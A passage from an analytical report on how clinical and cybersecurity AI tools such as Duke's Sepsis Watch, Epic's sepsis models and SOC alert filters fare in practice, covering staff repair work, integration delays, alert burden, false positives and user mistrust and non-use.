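Closing the chatbot may even have been the right decision, since staff could get rosters and documents from systems the hospital was going to run anyway. The study cannot show how much each cause contributed to the decline. It draws on 12 users, and its theoretical framework focuses on mismatches between a tool and its surroundings. Yeow's team acknowledges that a different approach might have put more weight on power relations between managers and clinical staff.

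### What nurses did for Sepsis Watch

Duke's Sepsis Watch lasted longer, and it took a great deal of labour. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, according to Sendak and colleagues. In *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, she and Watkins use the term "repair work" for mending the routines and relationships that a new tool disrupts. Rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke.

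Nurses began reading the patient's full record before phoning a physician, which the designers had not planned. One called this "due diligence". Another described opening a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the antibiotics already given, to show the physician that this was not a cold call. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they also grouped patients by area of the emergency department to make fewer calls, avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

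The work went beyond phone calls. Head nurses also held pizza parties to build enthusiasm among their colleagues, according to *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), a reprint of a 2020 article. Hao also writes that the nurses decided to make only one call a day, covering several patients. A single daily call is hard to reconcile with a model that predicts sepsis within four hours, and the nurses' accounts in Sandhu's study mention grouping calls but no daily limit.

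Even in the milder version, nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they called about a red card. Waiting made the call more convincing but used up some of the early warning the model was meant to provide.

Physicians also asked why the model had flagged a patient, but the software gave no reasons. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) that she "wouldn't have a good answer". Nurses could instead offer clinical facts from the patient's record, though these might have had little to do with the score. Other staff invented explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched the record for keywords, and one doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The project team changed its training and documentation after feedback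 from the nurses.

### Why the repair work went unseen

Part of the reason is what the hospital counted. Sendak and colleagues list every measure in the weekly reports to the project's governance committee: the number of patients on each list, how long they stayed there and whether they received each item of treatment on time. None recorded the time a nurse spent reading a chart or deciding when to ring. A well-prepared call that led to prompt antibiotics would have appeared in the report as a treatment success.

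Elish and Watkins argue that the field of AI gives invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", higher status than the daily labour that makes a tool function. The weekly reports fit that argument but do not establish it, since a committee might choose the measures in them simply because software can collect them.

The project accounted for some of this labour. It created a full-time post for working with frontline staff. The second version of the app gave nurses more room for comments, after they had started using a paper template alongside the first. Some nurses liked the new role. One told Sandhu and colleagues that it was better than turning and cleaning patients on the unit, because it "allows me to step back and use my mind in a different way".

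The calls may also have produced some of the benefit that people credited to the model. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the Data & Society report, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the calls kept sepsis in physicians' minds. A physician in Sandhu's study said that the programme had created "a lot more vigilance". Duke's planned evaluation compared patients before and after the launch, so it could not separate the model's effect from that of the nurses' calls. If the calls matter most, a hospital that buys the software without staffing them would miss most of the benefit.

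### Authority and blame

Sepsis Watch reversed the usual chain of command, in which physicians direct nurses. One nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?" on learning that nurses would be calling the attending physicians. Most of the nurses had never worked with those physicians. They became responsible for conveying warnings but had no power to act on them. One said the nurses did not argue when a physician ruled out sepsis, because "I don't actually see the patients themselves". Another thought physicians would react badly if someone from outside the department pressed them to start antibiotics.

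The tool also let other people see more of how physicians used their right to diagnose, because nurses asked about named patients and the committee saw the weekly totals. One physician described imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me". The early fear of malpractice claims is understandable, because overlooking sepsis is harder to defend after a colleague has telephoned to warn of it.

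People outside hospitals may see the same arrangement as a safeguard. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) examined discussions of healthcare AI and found that people often supported it on condition that clinicians keep the final say. A typical comment was "Doctors will always be liable." This liability reassures the public only if the physician has the time and information to disagree with the tool, and an emergency physician who takes the call between two other patients may have neither.

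Duke's team later stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. Calls about unfinished treatment originally went to a charge nurse who managed arrivals and was supposed to pass the message on. The team changed this so that the calls went directly to the patient's bedside nurse.

### Keeping the data coming

The nurses' work depended on a data feed that Duke had to build. Duke's $700 million electronic health record could not run the model, so the project team joined weekly calls with the hospital's IT staff and the record's vendor for six months to work out how to connect the two. The software then ran on live data for three months before anyone acted on its warnings. During this silent period, the team found and corrected changes in how the record formatted its data.

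Sendak and colleagues describe two monitoring pages that the team built to use after launch. One checks that the connections to the health record are working. The other shows daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Both are necessary because a feed can stop or keep running with wrong data. Users soon notice when a feed stops, as the chatbot's roster feed did. But if a laboratory changes its units, the scores still look normal, so the error may show only as a shift in the averages.

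The innovation team usually handed pilot projects to other departments after a year, but it kept this one, under the motto "we built it, we own it". A 55-inch screen in its office displayed the app and the model's output. The system was available 99.34% of the time over the six-month pilot, which implies a little over a day of downtime. The data stopped updating once.

Retraining Sepsis Watch is harder than keeping it online. The tool prompts clinicians to order tests and give drugs, and those actions are among its model's inputs. Records made after launch therefore reflect the tool's influence, including treatment of patients who never developed sepsis. A team that retrained the model on these records without accounting for that influence could train it to predict its own past warnings.

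The project took an estimated 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. The estimate excludes the students and clinical fellows who helped. Some of the investment went into infrastructure that Duke has since used for other models. Two community hospitals in the same group began using Sepsis Watch in June 2019. A hospital without Duke's in-house engineers would probably pay more or do less of the work.

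Duke may have succeeded where the chatbot's hospital failed because it invested in people. Its committee included leaders from each department involved and could change the workflow, whereas the chatbot's innovation centre had no power to make departments cooperate. But the two tools are very different, and a roster app did the same job as the chatbot, while nothing else at Duke did the job of Sepsis Watch. The Duke accounts also come largely from the people who built the system. Elish had separate funding but co-authored both papers by Sendak and colleagues. No hospital has run the tool without the repair work for comparison.

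AI tools in a SOC depend on data and upkeep in much the same way. If engineers replace the log collector and the field for the user's name starts arriving empty, an alert-ranking tool may keep producing scores without that information.

### Chest imaging across England

Both cases concern a single hospital or hospital group. In July 2023, the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a much larger programme, with £21 million to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, which chose the products. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024, using 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities,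 and 166 documents.

The programme expected networks to agree contracts by November 2023 and trusts to start using the tools in December. The three networks the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using AI on patients' scans, and by June 2025, eighteen months after the planned start, 43 were.

The trusts' own arrangements explain more of the variation than differences between models, which can't explain much because all ten networks chose products from the same two suppliers. Trusts used different systems for storing images and managing radiology work, so engineers often had to repeat the integration at each one. Each trust also had its own safety and data protection procedures and forms, and many would not or could not accept another trust's paperwork. Some committees that had to approve the tools met infrequently.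 Networks could select a product but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, and suppliers that lost bids caused further delays with complaints and legal challenges.

One network had already standardised its IT, so it did not have to repeat the integration work. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common image archive, which delayed the AI but might make the next tool easier to install. Interviewees said dedicated project managers helped a good deal. Where a trust had none, clinicians often managed the project on top of their usual work during a busy winter, even though the tool was meant to reduce their workload.

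Some of the repetition was useful. One site's hazard assessment identified a risk that staff might see the AI's output before being trained to use it, because the hospital did not set access to its imaging system for each individual. The site decided to keep a training log. A single national approval might well have missed this risk, because it arose from how that hospital managed access. The NHS could standardise the forms and still keep the local review.

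Many trusts lacked the infrastructure to measure the benefits. The programme released money only after trusts had supplied baseline figures, and seven networks struggled to produce them quickly, partly because staff had to link the separate systems that held them. Some senior clinicians also asked who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, even though radiology staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and their reading took precedence. The training did not answer this question.

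Ramsay and colleagues could explain the slow start, but the delays left them no time to study daily use, costs or effects on patients. Two networks did not take part, one because it was having extensive difficulties. The counts of working trusts cover the whole programme, but the explanations come from networks that were coping well enough to talk to researchers.

### What American health systems report

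*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader but less detailed survey from autumn 2024. The survey went to the 67 members of the Scottsdale Institute, an association of non-profit American health systems, and 43 completed it. Respondents reported how far they had deployed 37 kinds of tool but rated success only for ten broader categories.

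| Tool | Deployed in at least some areas | Category for the success rating | "High degree of success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and radiology | 90% | Diagnosis | 19% (5 systems) |
| Early detection of sepsis | 67% | Risk scores | 38% (13 systems) |
| Draft notes from conversations | 60% | Clinical documentation | 53% (21 systems) |
| Medical coding for billing | 45% | Billing and payment | 23% (7 systems) |

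The first row shows that nine in ten systems use imaging AI, but not that only one in five of those is pleased with it. Poon and colleagues say much the same in their discussion, but the success rating also covers digital pathology and other diagnostic tools, and it includes systems that were still developing or piloting them. If five systems are 19% of those that gave a rating, only about 26 gave one, although 38 had deployed imaging AI. The survey shows that few executives would call diagnostic AI highly successful despite its wide deployment, but not why. The products have also changed since 2024.

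The answers about barriers challenge the view that most failures are organisational. When asked for the two biggest obstacles, 77% of respondents chose immature AI tools, 47% financial concerns, 40% regulatory uncertainty, 17% low adoption by clinicians and 14% a lack of in-house expertise or technology.

These answers deserve some weight because the respondents had seen many tools, and many of those tools were probably immature. But the questionnaire offered only six barriers, which did not include upkeep or integration with other systems. A respondent whose hospital had spent months connecting a product to its image archive could reasonably have called that product immature. Only 7% chose a lack of leadership support, but most respondents were chief information officers or held similar posts, so they were partly judging themselves.

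## Alert burden: when a good model still overloads its users

Alert burden is the number of alerts staff must handle and the attention they take. It can be heavy even when a tool fits the work and is well maintained, because the events that hospitals and SOCs look for are rare. A heavy burden can cause alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen many alerts that needed no action respond more slowly or stop responding, even to true alerts. A hospital can measure its alert burden from software logs, but detecting alert fatigue requires tracking how staff responses change over time.

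### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Researchers use four main measures of how well a model separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Duke used to test Sepsis Watch, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true.

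Only PPV depends directly on prevalence, which is the share of all cases that have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The University of Michigan's results with a commercial sepsis model show the effect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a sepsis prevalence of 4.1% there, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83. At those rates, 10,000 hospital visits would produce the following results.

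| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 246 divided by 1,876, or 13%. The model wrongly flags only 17% of patients without sepsis, but there are so many of them that false alerts outnumber true ones by almost seven to one. If sepsis were five times as common and the model performed the same, the PPV would be about 48%. At Michigan's actual prevalence, the specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97% for the PPV to reach even 50% without the model missing more cases.

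### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The model comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors, and one factor was whether the patient had been given antibiotics. As with Sepsis Watch, doctors could therefore get alerts about sepsis they already suspected.

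Wong, Otles and colleagues tested this version on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and in 2021 reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, it caught 33% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 12%.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

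The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. But nurses had to deal with the extra alerts during a pandemic, whether or not the alerts were correct.

Two public hospitals in Houston turned on the same version in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. Clinicians saw a pop-up in 7,183 of them. Only 7.6% of those patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, although 31.4% had sepsis at some point during their stay. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

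### The second version in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. All four health systems had tuned the model locally. To compare them, the researchers set each health system's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

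| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | Threshold (0–100) | AUROC | Specificity | PPV per visit | Alerts per true alert, four-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 43 |

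MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A buyer who compared only AUROCs would expect MetroHealth's alerts to be correct more often.

Version 2 is clearly the better model. When the researchers ran version 1 silently on the same patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also gave more useful warnings. When it correctly flagged a patient, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which are signs that someone suspected sepsis. Even so, at least three-quarters of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that its AUROC is generally below those reported for other sepsis warning systems such as Duke's Sepsis Watch and TREWS.

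The results leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% to 20.0% elsewhere. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis patients with a timely alert from 60% to about 42%.

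The last column of the table looks much worse than the PPV because it counts scores instead of visits. The model rescores every patient every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for four hours adds about 16 alerts to the count. A nurse would not see them all if the hospital muted repeats. The figure also depends on the time window, and over the whole hospital stay it falls to between four and eight alerts per true one.

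### Counting patients or counting scores

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 both by patient and by prediction, using the same data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. The model ran silently, without local tuning, at an alert threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

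The patient-level analysis counted each hospitalisation once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who didn't develop sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. The PPV was 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for each true one.

Every hour, the prediction-level analysis compared each patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV fell to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each true one.

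Suppose a patient triggers an alert two hours after arriving and another at 25 hours, then develops sepsis at 30 hours. The patient-level analysis records one success and leaves out the first alert, which the prediction-level analysis counts as false because no sepsis followed within eight hours. A patient who scores high for six hours but never develops sepsis counts as one error at the patient level and at least six at the prediction level. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had less time to trigger a false alert.

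The patient-level figures suit a decision staff make once per stay, such as whether to put someone on a watch list. The prediction-level figures are closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to respond to each alert without knowing who will later develop sepsis.

The AUROC of 0.62 may not apply to other hospitals. Wong and colleagues also did a prediction-level analysis with a four-hour window and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Their hospitals had tuned the model, which probably helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so giving higher scores in the early hours, when sepsis was most common, did not raise the model's AUROC. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from tuning and how much from the method.

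### What silencing repeat alerts costs

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the positive predictive value (PPV) low. Muting removes repeat alerts, both true and false, but doesn't make the first alert more accurate.

Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts can also hide useful warnings. With an eight-hour silence, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts were suppressing later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. This is plausible because 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours of a stay, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. An alert one hour after arrival would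 silence further alerts for that patient until the ninth hour, through much of the period when most sepsis cases began.

That result may overstate the harm. A nurse who examines a patient after the first alert may watch that patient more closely for the rest of the shift, in which case the muted alerts would have added little. Nobody saw the alerts in this study, so it cannot show how often that would happen. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the muted period, but neither study tested this.

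### What a local threshold can do

A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more cases. The right threshold for one hospital may be wrong for another, since the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer alerts but caught less than 60% of its cases. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold, but with more alerts.

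A single threshold may not suit all the patients in one hospital. In Boston, the model raised no alert for 99.2% of patients under 34 who did not have sepsis, but for only 67.8% of those over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, yet their alerts were less likely to be correct, with a PPV of 13.7% compared with 22.9% for the younger group. A ward for older people would therefore get far more false alerts than the hospital average. A higher threshold there would reduce false alerts, but the model would also miss more cases among the patients who get sepsis most often.

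To choose a threshold, a hospital needs recent cases with known outcomes and someone to analyse them. It also has to repeat the analysis when its patients change, as they did in the spring of 2020. This local validation lets managers decide how many missed cases to accept for a given number of alerts. It does not improve the model's ability to tell cases from non-cases, although retraining the model on local patients might.

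### What SOC analysts call a false positive

SOCs have the same problem, but the events they look for are rarer. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115.6 million network alerts generated between 2018 and 2022 at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

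At that rate, even a very accurate filter would pass on mostly false alerts. Suppose an AI tool kept 99% of the alerts linked to real attacks and 1% of the others. On a day with 24,000 alerts, analysts would get about 240, two or three of them real. The PPV would be about 1%, but analysts would have 99% fewer alerts to review.

Successful attacks were even rarer than successful alerts, because one attack can set off many alerts. After an intruder took over a database server in November 2021, the server's attempts to log in to other machines triggered 1,069 alerts of a single type. The SOC recorded 11 successful attacks in the whole period, and four of them could not be detected from the network alerts at any threshold.

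Most of the other alerts were not mistakes by the detector. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% as failed attacks. These figures come from one large research network, which outsiders can reach more easily than most company networks, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

The term "benign trigger" comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detectors overwhelming. The interviews showed that many of these "false positives" were accurate detections of harmless activity. One SOC was flooded with alerts about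 outdated versions of Java, which its customers were running and had no plans to replace.

A better detector would reduce false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened, but it would not reduce benign triggers unless it also had information about the organisation. The survey and interviews mostly concerned conventional tools, and only two of the 20 survey respondents used products based on machine learning.

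In an earlier study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed said that false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was that they could not see all the devices on the network. Interviewees dealt with false positives by adjusting the rules one by one, a process called tuning. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive, "but I am going to miss some of the true positives".

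Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly about words, since analysts who regard an alert as a benign trigger may not call it a false positive. The samples also differ, as 13 of Kokulu's 18 participants worked in their own organisation's SOC, while five of Alahmadi's seven SOCs were outside contractors. An in-house analyst can more easily find out why a server is behaving oddly, and contractors told Alahmadi's team that they passed on doubtful alerts to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. More recently, the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS, named false positives as the leading operational burden.

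### How many alerts nobody investigates

The best-known example of a neglected alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, which the company's SOC in Bangalore passed on to its SOC in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis team took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool, but Kokulu and colleagues describe the reason as unknown, so alert fatigue is only a possible explanation.

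Figures for how often this happens are weak. In the SANS research paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and attributes the finding to the SANS 2025 SOC survey. The survey's report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), contains no such figure. Fuchs also states in the summary, without naming a source, that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations.

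The following year's report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), is based on 444 responses and does not give the share of uninvestigated alerts either. Practitioners complained of too many alerts with no links drawn between them. Security executives most often chose a lack of visibility across the organisation as the biggest barrier (24%), which echoes Kokulu's interviews seven years earlier. The measure SOCs most commonly report is the number of incidents they handle (70% of respondents). That number excludes alerts nobody opened, so many managers may not know how many go unopened.

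The precise figures come from Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Its 2025 survey of nearly 300 security staff found that 40% of alerts went uninvestigated (Kohgadai, 2025, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*). In its 2026 survey of 250 people, the figure was 28% (Expert Insights, 2026, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*). The drop might reflect wider use of AI or a different group of respondents. Both figures are what people reported, not counts from their systems.

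In the 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. This figure does not show how often ignored alerts become incidents, because a respondent whose SOC ignored a million alerts would count towards the 60% even if only one became a serious incident. A SOC may also reasonably leave an alert uninvestigated when its trigger is known to be benign.

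In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define alert fatigue more strictly, as exceeding a SOC's own limit on any of three measures: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The third is the best evidence of fatigue. An understaffed SOC could leave many alerts unopened even if its analysts were fresh and careful.

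### What settles an alert

An alert changes the odds that something is wrong, and staff can revise those odds using local knowledge. At Michigan, the odds of sepsis before an alert were about 1 to 23. An alert multiplies them by the model's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate (0.60 ÷ 0.17, or about 3.5), which raises them to roughly 1 to 7. If a nurse then notices something that is five times as common in patients with sepsis as in others, the odds rise to about 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. This calculation works only if the nurse's observation is new information. A fever already in the record may have contributed to the model's score, so counting it again would exaggerate the risk.

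Local knowledge can settle a SOC alert more decisively, because it may fully explain the activity. Analysts gave Alahmadi and colleagues several examples. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then found that the customer had just bought it. Another was puzzled by a network whose traffic stopped on Fridays until it considered the customer's working week. A third customer sold a product whose name included "drop table", a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

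A SOC can write some of this knowledge into a rule, so that the same harmless activity doesn't trigger another alert. But Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the blind spots that blanket suppression creates. The SOC with the "drop table" customer could not switch off the alarm without missing a real attack of that kind. A hospital has less scope to suppress alerts, because a patient who was well this morning may have sepsis tonight.

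Much of what analysts know is also hard to write down. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC staff real alarms from their own centre. The staff decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. An AI tool that learned from their verdicts might copy their decisions without the knowledge behind them, and then fail when circumstances changed.

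An investigation agent could do some of the checking by looking up a customer's working hours or recent acquisitions. There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that few involved tests in working SOCs. An agent would also need someone to have recorded the relevant facts. An analyst in Alahmadi's study described a surge of unusual traffic that the network team at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

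## Mistrust and non-use

The attitude of mistrust and the behaviour of non-use often occur together in staff who have handled many false alerts, but neither proves the other. People also use tools they doubt and ignore tools they think well of. A manager who sees low use therefore does not yet know whether staff need reassurance, a better tool or more time.

Mistrust is justified when it is calibrated to how the tool performs on the task. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, 13% of the hospital visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 4.1% of all visits. A nurse there would usually be right to expect a given alert to be false, but wrong to conclude that the alerts are worthless, because sepsis is about three times as common among flagged visits as among all visits. Non-use needs a separate judgement, because ignoring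 even an accurate tool can be sensible if checking its output takes longer than doing the work, or if the user already knows the answer.

### Doubtful users and satisfied non-users

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Of these, 68% said their organisation used AI in security, but only 19% had high trust in its recommendations. One respondent trusted it "for correlation, not for action", the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. It is unclear from these figures how many doubters use AI themselves, because the 68% refers to use by their organisations.

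Nurses also see AI as useful but have doubts about it. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 10 of 14 participants mentioned distrust of AI or the risk of depending on it too much. One nurse sometimes suspected that its information was wrong, and another called it a helpful tool but not a replacement. In *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, nurses asked about using AI in their work most often reported slight trust in it and expected it to be moderately useful.

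People also commonly leave AI tools unused without mistrusting them. The senior physicians who neglected their hospital's chatbot had no particular objection to its answers, but they could already find them on their office computers. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* reports that staff in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit said a new tool had to offer more than they already knew. "I'd have to see it out-think me," one said. By that standard, a correct warning about a patient the whole team is already watching has no value.

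### Radiologists who welcomed AI and ignored it

The best evidence that people's attitudes toward AI do not determine whether they use it comes from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. The study covered 40 radiologists and over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own neural network tool, which gave results without explaining them. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result, and the two usually differed in all three departments.

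Lung specialists took disagreements with the AI tool seriously. When it circled a possible nodule, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring CT slices, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another found the tool offline, phoned a technician and waited before reluctantly writing her report without it.

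Breast specialists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. Each typically evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each case. One called the AI "just another step for me to do". Another said it detected tiny calcium deposits better than she did, but also marked many that did not matter.

The third tool estimated the age of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by comparing the X-ray with a book of standard images at one-year intervals. They had welcomed the tool because the task seemed like simple pattern recognition. But it gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which they had no way to check. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same X-ray and the same book again, and rarely changed their minds. In published tests, the tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases,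 so some of the disagreements over months may have made no difference to the diagnosis.

All three groups had similarly positive views of new technology, including AI, so attitude cannot explain why only the lung specialists used the results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on whether the AI reduced the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time was available and how much other evidence there was to check a result against. For example, a CT scan offers many views of a suspicious spot, while a hand X-ray offers only one view. These explanations are plausible, but three departments are too few to show which of these factors mattered.

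The study also cannot show whether the non-use was justified, because the researchers had no data on long-term patient outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images of an area the AI had not marked, and the new images looked benign. Following the AI might have spared her the visit. But most women who have a mammogram do not have cancer, so even a poor tool is usually right when it marks nothing.

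### A bank's unused models

*We Really Need the Help of AI* (Slavova and Zhauniarovich, 2025) is a study of AI non-use in the cybersecurity department of a large international bank. The department had several hundred employees and its own data scientists, who built machine learning models to filter alerts and find anomalies. The project ran from February to August 2024, according to the master's thesis behind the study, *Adoption of AI in Cybersecurity* (Slavova, 2024). An informal poll had suggested that few staff used the AI tools available to them. To find out why, the researchers interviewed six security analysts, six data scientists and three leaders for about 45 minutes each, and proposed seven root causes.

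| Proposed root cause | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Organisational culture | Staff were used to fixed detection rules and dashboards, and struggled to act on a model's output |
| Ineffective feedback | Analysts held back criticism in formal meetings |
| Weak management support | Senior managers expressed support, but it did not reach their teams, and there was no central platform for building and running models |
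| Inefficient processes | Data had many owners and uneven quality, and analysts heard about one model only when it was ready |
| Data scientists' lack of security knowledge | They worked for long periods on models that produced too many false positives |
| Analysts' lack of AI knowledge | Analysts saw the models as "magic" and could not interpret unexpected results |
| Job fears | Analysts expected AI to replace some of them |

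Slavova and Zhauniarovich inferred the links between these causes and the low use from what people told them. They did not test the links, which they describe as "not empirically proven". How the causes are sorted is also a matter of judgement. Slavova's thesis lists eight causes, three of which concern analysts' understanding of AI, the transparency of the models and the explanations of their output. Only the later article lists the data scientists' lack of security knowledge as a root cause, so it places more of the responsibility on the people who built the models.

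The sample probably understates the doubts. Four of the six analysts used machine learning tools or had helped to develop them, so they may have liked AI more than their colleagues did. The researchers tried to compensate by asking people about their colleagues' views as well as their own.

### Lost confidence and hidden non-use

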